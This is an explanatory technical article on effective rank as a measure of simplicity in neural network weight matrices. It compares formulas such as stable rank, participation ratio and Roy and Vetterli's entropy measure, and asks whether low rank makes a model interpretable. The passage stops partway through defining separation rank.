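# Effective rank as a measure of simplicity in neural networks, and whether low rank makes a model interpretable

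## The question and the linear algebra behind it

Effective rank measures how many directions carry most of a matrix's size. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and a neural network consists largely of matrices. Training adjusts their entries, called weights, until the network does its task well. A matrix with thousands of rows and columns sometimes has nearly all of its size in a handful of directions. Some researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute and how, take this as a hopeful sign.

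The boldest hope for low rank is that when a few eigenvalues dominate the matrix that governs a computation, the computation is simple and a person can understand it. (An eigenvalue measures how strongly a matrix acts along one of its special directions.) Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) make a weaker claim in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, which studies networks whose layers multiply two weighted sums of the input together. They found that a few directions often reproduce an output well, which they say makes interpretation "potentially easier". They also warn that each direction is not guaranteed to stand for only one thing.

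Other papers make less cautious claims. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* splits the weights of GPT-2, an early family of OpenAI language models, into "orthogonal, interpretable rank-1 subspaces". *Beyond Components* similarly splits the building blocks of language models to find separate computations inside a single block.

The mathematics behind all this is solid and fairly short. The trouble, where there is trouble, starts after the mathematics ends.

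### Layers, matrices and rank

A layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another in two steps. First, it multiplies the input by a matrix, which produces a list of weighted sums of the inputs. Each row of the matrix supplies the weights for one sum. Then it applies a fixed function called a nonlinearity to each sum. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero. Without nonlinearities, a deep network would be equivalent to a single matrix, the product of its layers' matrices.

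A list of n numbers can be treated as an arrow in n-dimensional space. The arrow's direction depends on the ratios between the numbers, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. The mathematician Strang, in *Matrices of Data and Singular Values*, illustrates rank one with the French flag: written as a grid of colours, every row is the same row of blue, white and red, so one column times one row gives the whole picture. His smallest numerical example is

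$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row of S is twice the first, so multiplying S by any input (x₁, x₂) gives (x₁ + 2x₂) times the arrow (1, 2). The output depends on the input only through the number x₁ + 2x₂.

Now nudge the entries a little:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 1.8 \\ 1.8 & 4.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Neither row is a multiple of the other any more, so the rank has risen from one to two, although Q does almost the same thing as S to most inputs. A small change to a matrix can change its strict rank in this way, and matrices of real data or trained weights usually have the largest rank their shape allows. Effective rank is an attempt to count only the directions that matter, and there are several competing formulas for it.

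### Taking a matrix apart

Q is symmetric: the entry in row 1, column 2 equals the entry in row 2, column 1. An eigenvector of a square matrix is an arrow that the matrix stretches, shrinks or flips without turning it off its line, and the eigenvalue is the factor. For Q a reader can check this by hand. It turns (1, 2) into (5, 10), so the eigenvalue is 5, and it turns (2, −1) into (1, −0.5), so the eigenvalue is 0.5. The two arrows are perpendicular. This is no accident, since by the spectral theorem every symmetric matrix with n rows has n mutually perpendicular eigenvectors with real eigenvalues. Writing qᵢ for the eigenvectors, scaled to length one, and λᵢ for the eigenvalues,

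$$Q = \sum_i \lambda_i\, q_i q_i^T.$$

Each term is a column times a row, hence a matrix of rank one. This sum is the eigendecomposition. For the example it reads

$$Q = 5\cdot\tfrac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} + 0.5\cdot\tfrac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first term is S again.

Symmetric matrices matter here because they describe how pairs of inputs combine. The expression xᵀQx, with Q as above, is 1.4x₁² + 3.6x₁x₂ + 4.1x₂². The middle term is a nuisance for anyone trying to say what each input contributes, because it depends on both at once. In terms of the eigenvectors the same quantity is

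$$(x_1 + 2x_2)^2 + 0.1\,(2x_1 - x_2)^2,$$

two squares with no cross term between them. Pearce and colleagues rely on exactly this: every output of a bilinear layer has the form xᵀQx for some symmetric Q, and the eigenvectors split it into pieces that do not interact.

Most weight matrices are not symmetric, and many are not even square. For these there is the singular value decomposition, or SVD, which exists for every matrix W:

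$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T.$$

The vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. The σᵢ, called the singular values, are never negative and by convention are listed from largest to smallest. Each term takes the input's component along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values. For a symmetric matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues, so an eigenvalue of −3 gives a singular value of 3.

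The spectrum of a matrix is the list of its singular values, or of its eigenvalues if the matrix is symmetric. The spectral energy is the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix. For Q it is 25 + 0.25 = 25.25, and the first direction accounts for 99 per cent of it. When people say that a few eigenvalues dominate, they mean that a few values account for most of the energy, as they do here.

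### The best approximation of a given rank

Truncation keeps the k largest terms of the decomposition and drops the others. Could some cleverer matrix of rank k do better? Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, showed that none can. They measured the distance between two matrices by squaring the differences between corresponding entries, adding them up and taking the square root. By that measure no matrix of rank k lies closer to the original than its truncation, and the distance that remains is

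$$\sqrt{\sigma_{k+1}^2 + \sigma_{k+2}^2 + \dots}$$

The best approximation is also unique, unless the last singular value kept equals the first one dropped.

A similar result holds for a worst-case measure of error, the largest factor by which the difference between the two matrices stretches any input. Truncation is again the best choice, and its error is σₖ₊₁, the largest singular value dropped. *Low-rank approximation*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a short proof. The first k + 1 input directions v₁, …, vₖ₊₁ span a space of k + 1 dimensions, so any matrix B of rank k must send some arrow w of length one in this space to zero. The original matrix stretches every arrow in the space by a factor of at least σₖ₊₁, so B's error on w is at least σₖ₊₁. Truncation's error on an arrow of length one is never more than σₖ₊₁.

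In the running example, truncating Q to rank one drops the eigenvalue 0.5 and leaves S. On the input (1, 1), S approximates Q well, giving (3, 6) where Q gives (3.2, 5.9). On the input (2, −1), Q gives (1, −0.5) and S gives (0, 0), so the approximation loses the whole output. An error of 0.5 is small next to 5, but it falls entirely on one direction, and the theorem does not depend on which inputs the network will receive. Eckart and Young stated explicitly that their criterion weights every entry of the matrix equally. If inputs near (2, −1) are common, or rare but important, the 99 per cent figure is misleading.

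### Three senses of "interpretable"

The other half of the conditional, that a person can understand the computation, is vaguer than the "few eigenvalues" half, and machine learning researchers have long tolerated that. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and asked that any such claim first define the term. Two of his definitions apply directly to matrices. A third requirement, faithfulness, is not one of his categories, though he gives a good reason for wanting it.

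A model is **simulatable** if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the output. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton points out that human capacity is so limited that the disagreement spans only a few orders of magnitude. By this standard, even a linear model or a decision tree is opaque if it is big enough. He adds that a large model may need little computation for one prediction, since a prediction from a huge decision tree follows a single path from root to leaf. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts this definition and caps the depth of ordinary decision trees so that they meet it.

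**Decomposability.** A person can state what each input, parameter and calculation means. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might stand for all patients whose blood pressure exceeds some value. This sense requires meaningful inputs, which rules out many models with heavily processed inputs. Lipton also warns that a meaning can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

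An explanation is **faithful** if it matches what the network computes, including on inputs that weren't used to build the explanation. Lipton warns about a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second model learns to explain them in words by imitating human players' explanations. The second model's explanations may sound right but have little to do with how the first model chose.

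Even the rank-one matrix S can be interpretable in one of these senses but not in others. S is simulatable because anyone can compute x₁ + 2x₂ in their head. It is not decomposable if x₁ and x₂ are unlabeled numbers from an earlier layer, because their weighted sum then has no stated meaning. As an explanation of Q, it is also unfaithful on (2, −1), where S returns zero and Q does not.

### The inference in four steps

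With the terms fixed, the route from a spectrum to a person's understanding looks like this:

1. A concentrated spectrum gives an accurate low-rank substitute for the matrix.
2. The substitute has few parts.
3. Few parts make a short explanation.
4. Each part means something to a person.

Each step can fail on its own, and only the accuracy claim has a theorem anywhere near it.

That theorem concerns the accuracy of the weights, but users care about the accuracy of the network's behaviour. There is some evidence that the smallest singular values are not just noise. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the spectra of trained language models with those that random matrix theory predicts for pure noise. The largest singular values depart from the prediction, as expected, but so do the smallest. Where the departures occur, the singular vectors overlap considerably with the main directions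 of variation in the network's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. This evidence is indirect, since a value can differ from noise and still be safe to drop, but it does mean that the assumption that small singular values are negligible needs to be tested.

The number of directions in a matrix's decomposition may not match the number of parts in the computation. Researchers call a direction in the activations a feature if it represents something a person can name. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all perpendicular. For example, three features can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, with some interference between them. A matrix that acts on that plane has rank at most two, so its decomposition gives at most two directions, although a person would want to know about all three features.

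Low rank also does not guarantee a short explanation. A limit on a decision tree's depth caps the number of yes-or-no questions between input and output, and each question is short, whereas a limit on rank caps the number of directions, each of which may involve every input. A rank-one matrix on 512 inputs reduces its input to a single weighted sum, but that sum can have up to 512 terms. Whether it counts as a short explanation depends on whether the weights form a pattern that a person can take in at a glance, such as a pen stroke in an image, and the spectrum does not show this.

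Linear algebra gives the least support to the last step, from parts to meanings. *Low-rank approximation* applies truncation to a colour photograph of peppers, 512 pixels on each side, treating each colour as a matrix. With 30 terms per colour the picture is decent but has visible errors, and with 100 it is hard to tell from the original. Although the sum closely matches the photograph, each term is just one column pattern times one row pattern, which looks like a kind of plaid, and no viewer would recognise a pepper in it.

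Another popular way to look for meaningful directions is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of candidate features. Unlike in an eigendecomposition, there can be far more entries than the activations have dimensions, and the entries need not be perpendicular. But the SAE is fitted to a sample of data and may misrepresent the network. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* makes this objection and counts fidelity to the original weights as an advantage of the SVD. The SVD reproduces the weights exactly if one keeps every term, but then the explanation is no shorter than the matrix, and dropping terms to shorten it makes it approximate. Pearce and colleagues combine the two approaches in deeper networks, using SAEs to choose which outputs to analyse before computing eigenvectors.

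Eckart and Young showed how to find the best low-rank approximation of a matrix, and they treated whether its components were meaningful as an empirical question. They were writing for psychologists, who had tables of many people's scores on many tests and postulated that a few underlying abilities explained them. To check whether the components could be those abilities, Eckart and Young proposed giving the same tests to two separate groups and approximating each group's scores separately. If the two approximations shared the same test directions, within reasonable error, it would be appropriate to interpret the components as abilities. The singular values would still be hard to interpret. Eckart and Young suggested that their squares, suitably scaled, measured the product of two variances, one for the people and one for the tests. They rejected the more obvious interpretation, that the scaled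 squares measured the variance of ability within each group, as untenable because people and tests enter the calculation symmetrically.

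## Ways to compute the effective rank of a matrix

The usual formulas for effective rank reduce the singular values of a matrix to one number. When k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, nearly every formula gives k. The formulas give different results when the values are uneven, as they are in trained weights.

Different formulas for effective rank can give very different values for the same matrix. An example is a 100 × 100 matrix whose largest singular value is 10 and whose other 99 singular values are all 1. The simplest such matrix multiplies the first input by 10 and copies the other 99 unchanged. We could fairly describe it as a rank-one matrix plus some minor components or as a full-rank matrix with one strong direction, and there are formulas that support each description.

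### Counting values above a cut-off

The numerical rank is the number of singular values larger than some tolerance. Software needs a tolerance because computers round. If one column of a matrix is an exact combination of the others, the smallest singular value should be zero, but rounding errors usually leave a tiny positive number instead. NumPy's *linalg.matrix_rank*, the rank function in a popular Python library, therefore uses the default tolerance

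$$\tau = \sigma_1 \times \max(m, n) \times \varepsilon,$$

where m and n are the numbers of rows and columns and ε is the relative precision of the computer's arithmetic. In ordinary double precision ε is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the tolerance for the example is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ and the numerical rank is 100.

This default only guards against rounding error, and the rank it gives for trained weights is rarely informative. *SETOL* (2025), a theory of why trained networks work, even predicts that a well-trained rectangular layer has full rank. NumPy's documentation suggests a larger tolerance when the entries come from measurements with a known uncertainty, but trained weights have no such uncertainty. A researcher who wants to count only the directions that matter therefore has to choose the tolerance by hand. In the example, any tolerance below 1 gives a rank of 100, while any tolerance from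 1 up to 10 gives a rank of 1.

A second way to count is to ask how many directions it takes to reach a fraction θ of the spectral energy:

$$r_\theta = \min\Big\{\, r : \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i^2 \ \ge\ \theta \sum_i \sigma_i^2 \Big\}.$$

The example has a total energy of 100 + 99 = 199. The large direction carries 100 units, so it is enough on its own to capture 50 per cent. Capturing 90 per cent, or 179.1 units, also takes 80 of the small directions, making 81 in all, and capturing 99 per cent takes 99 directions. This measure translates directly into accuracy, because by Eckart and Young's theorem, keeping the first r_θ terms leaves a squared error of at most 1 − θ of the energy. Its disadvantage is that someone has to choose θ, and in this example raising θ from 50 to 90 per cent raises the effective rank from 1 to 81.

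Other rules choose the cut-off from the spectrum itself. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022) collects seven effective ranks, including an "elbow" rule. This rule plots the singular values in order, draws a straight line from the largest to the smallest, finds the value farthest from the line and counts the values before it. The example has a very sharp elbow at the second value, so its elbow rank is 1.

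### Stable rank

The stable rank is the spectral energy divided by the square of the largest singular value:

$$\mathrm{sr}(W) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

Many papers call the numerator the squared Frobenius norm. The stable rank lies between 1 and the rank. For the example, it is 199/100 = 1.99.

A matrix with two important directions, whose only nonzero singular values are 10 and 9.95, has the same stable rank. The scores match because stable rank depends only on the largest singular value and the total energy. The reciprocal of the stable rank is the share of the energy in the top direction, here about 50 per cent. A stable rank very close to 1 therefore means that one direction has nearly all the energy. When the stable rank is 2, the top direction has half the energy, and the rest could be in one other direction or spread over many.

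Stable rank suits the problem it came from, which was approximating a huge matrix from a small random sample of it. Rudelson and Vershynin's *Sampling from large matrices* judged the error by the worst case and showed that a sample whose size grows as r log r is enough, where r is the stable rank. In the example, dropping all 99 small directions leaves a worst-case error of 1, which is small compared with the largest value of 10. The same error is relatively much larger when measured by the square root of the sum of squares, at about 9.9 compared with a total size of about 14.1.

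*Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) describes another use of the stable rank, comparing noise with signal in a matrix's output. If the input has length one and independent random noise with variance one is added to every coordinate, the noise contributes 199 on average to the squared length of the output, while the input contributes at most 100. The ratio of noise to signal is therefore at least 1.99, the stable rank, and it equals 1.99 when the input lies along the top direction.

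Ipsen and Saibaba also show, using a matrix like the one in the example, that the stable rank lacks most of the properties of ordinary rank. Deleting the column that contains the 10 lowers the rank from 100 to 99 but raises the stable rank from 1.99 to 99. Multiplying by an invertible matrix never changes the rank, but it can move the stable rank to its maximum or minimum. In the example, changing the first input's units by a factor of ten turns the 10 into 1 or 100, depending on the direction of the conversion, and the stable rank becomes 100 or about 1.01.

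Stable rank can fall sharply during training even if only one singular value changes. Suppose a matrix has 100 singular values, all equal to 1, and training raises one of them to 10. The stable rank drops from 100 to 1.99, although the matrix acts on the other 99 directions exactly as before.

### Participation ratio

The participation ratio uses the whole spectrum:

$$\mathrm{PR}(W) = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}.$$

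For the example it is 199²/10,099, or about 3.9. Physicists use its reciprocal to tell whether a quantum state spreads over a whole material or sits on a few sites. Neuroscientists use the ratio itself as the dimension of a population's activity. *Differential Functionalism* (2026), a paper on the structure of conscious experience that simply calls it "effective rank", rewrites the formula in a helpful way. If r is the rank, and μ and s² are the mean and variance of the r non-zero squared singular values, then

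$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{r}{1 + s^2/\mu^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals the rank when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, and is lower when they are uneven. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) points out that if one of n equal eigenvalues shrinks towards zero, the ratio falls smoothly from n to n − 1, while the ordinary rank stays at n until that eigenvalue reaches zero and then drops to n − 1.

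The participation ratio is below four here, despite the 100 non-zero directions, because the top direction holds half the energy. The ratio is one divided by the chance that two units of energy, picked independently at random, belong to the same direction. Both picks land on the top direction about a quarter of the time, so the ratio cannot exceed 4, whether the other half of the energy is spread over 99 directions or 99,000.

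### Roy and Vetterli's entropy measure

Many machine learning papers that report an "effective rank" use the definition from Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* (2007). Their motivation came from signal processing, where one sometimes has to adjust a parameter until a matrix loses rank. Rank is a whole number, so gradient methods can't minimize it directly. The usual substitute was to shrink one small singular value, but this is very sensitive to noise and requires knowing the target rank in advance. Roy and Vetterli wanted a smooth measure that used all the singular values.

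They divide each singular value by the sum of them all, so that the results behave like probabilities, and take the exponential of the entropy:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank}(W) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Entropy measures how evenly a set of shares is spread. It is zero when one share makes up the whole total and log n when n shares are equal, so its exponential can be read as a count from 1 to n. In the example, the singular values add up to 109, the top share is 10/109, or about 9 per cent, and each of the others is a little under 1 per cent. The entropy is 4.48, so the effective rank is about 88.

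Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank lies between 1 and the rank, and that it equals the rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal. They also prove that transposing the matrix, rotating it or multiplying it by a non-zero constant does not change its effective rank. For symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues, they prove that the effective rank of a sum is at most the sum of the effective ranks.

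Their example is a 4 × 4 correlation matrix that depends on one number, ρ. Its rank is 4 for every ρ strictly between −1 and 1, but its effective rank is 4 at ρ = 0, about 3.1 at ρ = 0.5 and about 1.5 at ρ = 0.9. They also used the measure to locate sources of diffusion from a few measurements. With a little noise added, minimising the effective rank still found the right parameter, while the smallest singular value was almost no help in finding it.

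Roy and Vetterli use a theorem that Campbell proved in 1960 to explain what it means to have 88 effective dimensions. They treat the singular values as the variances of uncorrelated coefficients in a random vector. In this example, the vector has 100 coefficients, one with variance 10 and the rest with variance 1. If we draw R such vectors independently and form every product that takes one coefficient from each, we get 100^R products, many of which contribute very little to the total variance. Campbell's theorem gives the number of products, K, that we have to keep for the relative error to vanish as R grows, and K^{1/R} tends to the effective rank. On average, then, about 88 of the 100 coefficients in each vector are significant.

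This interpretation is sound, but it applies to a random vector whose variances equal the singular values, which a weight matrix does not normally produce. If the matrix receives uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, the variance of its outputs along each singular direction is proportional to the square of the singular value. Applying Campbell's theorem to those outputs gives the exponential of the entropy of the normalized squared values, which is about 20 for the example. A poster by Roy and Vetterli lists finding an interpretation that doesn't involve random vectors as an open question.

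### Why one matrix is nearly rank two and nearly full rank

The example has now scored 1.99, 3.9, 20, 81 and 88. Apart from the 81, which depends on a threshold, these numbers come from a single family. Thépaut and Verzelen (2021), in *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix*, take the family from ecology, where Hill numbers measure how many species a habitat effectively has. For shares pᵢ that add up to one, the Hill number of order s is

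$$N_s = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,s}\Big)^{1/(1-s)}.$$

At order 0 this counts the non-zero shares. As s approaches 1 it becomes the exponential of the entropy, at order 2 it is the participation ratio, and as s grows without limit it becomes one over the largest share. The lower the order, the more the small singular values count. The other choice is whether to compute the shares from the singular values or from their squares. For the example the two choices give:

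| Shares computed from | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 100 | 88.2 | 59.7 | 10.9 |
| Squared singular values | 100 | 19.7 | 3.9 | 1.99 |

The 88.2 is Roy and Vetterli's effective rank, the 10.9 is the nuclear rank, and the 1.99 is the stable rank. Squaring the singular values raises the top direction's share from 9 per cent to 50 per cent, and a higher order gives that share more influence. Thibeault and colleagues prove that part of this ordering holds for every matrix: stable rank ≤ nuclear rank ≤ Roy and Vetterli's effective rank ≤ rank. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) adds that the participation ratio never exceeds the exponential of the entropy when both are computed from the same shares.

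A matrix has no single correct effective rank, because the formulas measure different properties. One formula can give "nearly rank two" because it measures the size of the largest direction, while another gives "nearly full rank" for the same matrix because it counts how many directions have a comparable size.

The energy count is the relevant measure for a claim that a few directions can stand in for the matrix. The other measures do not give the number of directions to keep. The example has a stable rank of 1.99, but keeping two directions retains only 101 of the 199 units of energy, about 51 per cent. Keeping four, as the participation ratio might suggest, retains 52 per cent, and keeping 20 retains 60 per cent.

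However, Thépaut and Verzelen give a statistical reason to use the participation ratio. When a matrix can only be observed with noise, sums of even powers of its singular values are much easier to estimate than other sums. The participation ratio needs only the second and fourth powers, while Roy and Vetterli's measure needs the singular values themselves and their logarithms, so noise in the small singular values distorts it more.

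### What negative eigenvalues change

A symmetric matrix's singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so every formula above ignores the eigenvalues' signs. This makes no difference for a covariance matrix, which records how strongly a set of variables vary together, because it is positive semidefinite, meaning that none of its eigenvalues is negative. The symmetric matrices Q that describe the outputs of a bilinear layer can have negative eigenvalues, and ignoring the signs then causes three problems.

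Two matrices can have the same effective rank but behave differently because their eigenvalues differ in sign. Let a and b be the components of an input along two eigenvectors. If both eigenvalues are 3, the output is 3a² + 3b², which is positive unless a and b are both zero. If the eigenvalues are 3 and −3, the output is 3a² − 3b², which can be positive or negative, and is zero whenever a and b have the same magnitude. Every formula gives both matrices an effective rank of 2.

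Some shortcuts also fail when a matrix has negative eigenvalues. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures how varied language models' answers are, computes the participation ratio of a covariance matrix Σ as tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²), where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries and equals the sum of the eigenvalues. This formula gives the ratio for the unsquared eigenvalues of Σ without computing them individually. But for a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues of 10 (once), 1 (49 times) and −1 (50 times), the trace is only 9, and the formula gives 81/199, or 0.41, even though the rank is 100. Using the absolute values of the eigenvalues gives 59.7. Ipsen and Saibaba define a related measure, the trace divided by the largest singular value, only for positive semidefinite matrices, which have no negative eigenvalues.

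The rule for sums also fails in general. Roy and Vetterli proved it for positive semidefinite matrices and said it was not clear whether it held for others. The 100 × 100 diagonal matrices with entries 10, 1, …, 1 and −9, 0, …, 0 have effective ranks of about 88 and exactly 1, but their sum is the identity matrix, which has effective rank 100. If a matrix is split into pieces that are not all positive semidefinite, the sum of their effective ranks therefore may not be an upper bound on the effective rank of the whole.

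### Low compared with what?

A large square matrix of pure noise has a stable rank of about a quarter of its number of rows, so a stable rank of 25 for a 100 × 100 matrix is about what noise would give.

Random numbers don't produce a flat spectrum. Before training, a network's weights are independent random draws, and *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* (2024) sets out the law, due to Marchenko and Pastur, that their spectrum follows. Take a matrix with M rows and N columns, where N is at most M, let r = N/M, and give the entries variance 1/M. For large matrices the squared singular values x have the density

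$$P(x) = \frac{\sqrt{(x_+ - x)(x - x_-)}}{2\pi r x}, \qquad x_\pm = (1 \pm \sqrt{r})^2.$$

For a square matrix r is 1, so the squared values run from 0 to 4. The spectrum falls away steadily from its largest value to almost nothing, with no learning involved. Integrating the law gives the effective ranks of a large square random matrix, shown here per 100 dimensions next to those of the example:

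| Measure | Example | Random square matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.99 | 25 |
| Participation ratio of squared values | 3.9 | 50 |
| Exponential of entropy, squared values | 20 | 61 |
| Directions for 90% of energy | 81 | 51 |
| Roy and Vetterli's effective rank | 88 | 80 |

The example matrix is far more concentrated than a random matrix when measured by stable rank, slightly less concentrated by Roy and Vetterli's measure, and much less concentrated by the energy count. The last two measures give this result because the example's 99 small singular values are equal, while a random matrix's values trail off towards zero. Two papers using different measures could therefore compare the same trained matrix with the same baseline and reach opposite conclusions about which is more concentrated.

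The baseline also depends on the matrix's shape. For a random matrix with four times as many rows as columns, the law gives a stable rank of 44 and a participation ratio of 80 for every 100 columns, compared with 25 and 50 for a square matrix. A difference of that size between two layers may therefore be due only to their shapes.

The safest comparison is with the same network's weights before training, or with random matrices of the same shape. Another option is to shuffle the trained weights, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) does this and checks the shuffled layers against the Marchenko–Pastur law. According to the paper, the largest singular value of a random matrix fluctuates around the edge of the predicted distribution, so only a value clearly beyond those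 fluctuations is evidence of structure.

Trained weights depart from the Marchenko–Pastur law, though often less than one might expect. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) found that most singular values still followed a modified Marchenko–Pastur curve after training, with a few large ones outside it, and argued that those few held what the network had learned. That suggests measuring effective rank by counting the singular values too large to be noise. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) treats values inside the curve as noise and those outside as signal. For a square matrix, one of the counts that Thibeault and colleagues list includes only singular values above about 2.86 times the median. It gives an effective rank of 1 for the 100-value example.

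These counts assume that a trained matrix is a low-rank signal plus noise, and that assumption is doubtful. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) uses it but calls it a modelling device, not a claim about trained networks. *Small Singular Values Matter* found signs of learning among the smallest values too. It also found that the departure from noise varies with what a matrix does. In transformers, the design behind most language models, the query matrices, which help decide which earlier words to draw on, departed further from noise than the matrices that process what the model retrieves from those words, a difference that an average over all of a model's matrices would hide.

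### What a paper has to report

Papers use "effective rank" and related names for different quantities. Rudelson and Vershynin call the stable rank "numerical rank", a name most software uses for the number of singular values above a tolerance. Mokhtari, Haddadi and Rezaii (2026), in *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling*, define effective rank as the entropy itself, without taking its exponential, and say it is similar to the stable rank in practice. For the 100-value example, the entropy is 4.48, which is close to the maximum of log 100, or 4.61, but a reader who took it for a number of directions would think the matrix had very low rank. Zerihun (2025), in *Estimating the Effective Rank of Vision Transformers via Low-Rank Factorization*, quotes Roy and Vetterli's definition but uses a different measure. He trained low-rank copies of one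 image classifier and reported the ranks, roughly 16 to 34, at which a copy reached 85 to 95 per cent of the original's accuracy. One cannot compute these ranks from the original's singular values, because they depend on how well the retrained copies perform.

A paper therefore has to give its formula, including any threshold, and say whether it squares the singular values. The squaring can be implicit. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026), a study of training methods, applies Roy and Vetterli's formula both to weight matrices and to the covariance matrix of a layer's outputs. The eigenvalues of that covariance matrix are, up to a constant, the squared singular values of the table of outputs, so the same formula gives 88 for a weight matrix with the example's spectrum and 20 for a table of outputs with the same spectrum. Readers can notice this difference because the paper states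 both constructions.

A paper that measures the effective rank of activations also has to report the number of inputs, because the rank of a covariance matrix can't exceed that number. It also has to say whether it subtracted the mean activation first. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* got lower effective ranks without subtracting the mean, because the direction of the mean then dominates the spectrum.

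When a paper reports a single effective rank for several matrices, readers need to know how the values were combined. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* adds up the effective ranks of four blocks of weights. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) uses an average weighted by each matrix's number of parameters, which its authors chose because it correlated strongly with the damage from compression. The sum and the average are not comparable. The weighted average also needs to be tested on models that were not used to choose it.

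*Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026), a paper from outside machine learning, reports effective rank thoroughly but briefly. Its main measure is the energy count. Because that count depends on an arbitrary threshold, the paper also reports the entropy measure and the stable rank. It repeats the calculations with the averages removed. It also gives the matrix shapes and notes that every matrix has 51 singular values, so the spectra are directly comparable.

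For weight matrices, a report should also include the score of an untrained or random matrix of the same shape. A usable report on the 100-value example might give the type and size of the matrix (a 100 × 100 weight matrix), the exponential of the entropy of its unsquared singular values (88, against about 80 for random weights), and its stable rank (1.99, against about 25 for random weights).

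## From one matrix to a whole network's computation

A trained network has many weight matrices with nonlinearities between them, and none of the formulas so far applies to the whole network. A product of matrices never has a higher rank than any of its factors, but nonlinearities between the matrices can break that rule. Suppose a layer turns one number x into the pair (x, −x) and then replaces negative numbers with zero. Its weight matrix has rank one, but an input of 1 gives (1, 0) and an input of −2 gives (0, 2), which point in independent directions.

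Jacot (2022) writes in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* that there is "no single natural definition of rank for nonlinear functions". Researchers have proposed several definitions, and the same function can have rank 1 under some and rank 100 under others.

### What people measure

The simplest choice is to measure the effective rank of each weight matrix separately. Another option is to measure the effective rank of the trained weights minus the initial ones. This change can have low rank even when the trained matrix does not. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) found that in small networks with smooth nonlinearities and K outputs, a component of rank at most 2K accounted for nearly all of the change.

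Other papers measure the effective rank of a layer's activations over a dataset, arranged as a matrix with one column per input. This rank depends on the data as well as the network, so photographs of one breed of dog would probably give a lower rank than photographs of many different subjects. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2021) uses the related Gram matrix, whose entries give the similarity between the activations for each pair of inputs.

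The input-output Jacobian describes the function more directly. It is a matrix whose entry in row i, column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes. The Jacobian is constant for a linear network but varies with the input for a nonlinear one. Jacot defines the Jacobian rank as the highest rank the Jacobian reaches at any input.

Jacot's bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which two continuous functions, applied one after the other, reproduce the network's output with only k numbers passing between them. The network itself doesn't need to have a layer that narrow. The bottleneck rank is never lower than the Jacobian rank, but it can be higher. For example, a function that moves every point of a flat ring to the nearest point on its outer rim has a Jacobian rank of 1, because the output can only move along the rim. Its bottleneck rank is 2, because one number can't record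 a position on a closed loop without a jump somewhere, and a continuous function can't jump.

Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2024), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers*, ask instead how many directions of the input matter. For a function f with one output, the gradient ∇f(x) lists the slope with respect to each input. They average its outer product with itself over the inputs:

$$C_f = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^T\big].$$

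C_f is the expected gradient outer product. If an eigenvector of C_f has eigenvalue zero, moving the input along it never changes the output. The rank of C_f, which they call the index rank, is therefore the number of weighted sums of the inputs that f depends on. Their effective index rank counts the eigenvalues whose square roots exceed a chosen tolerance.

Separation rank applies to functions of two groups of inputs, x and y. It is the smallest R for which

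$$f(x, y) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} g_r(x)\,h_r(y).$$

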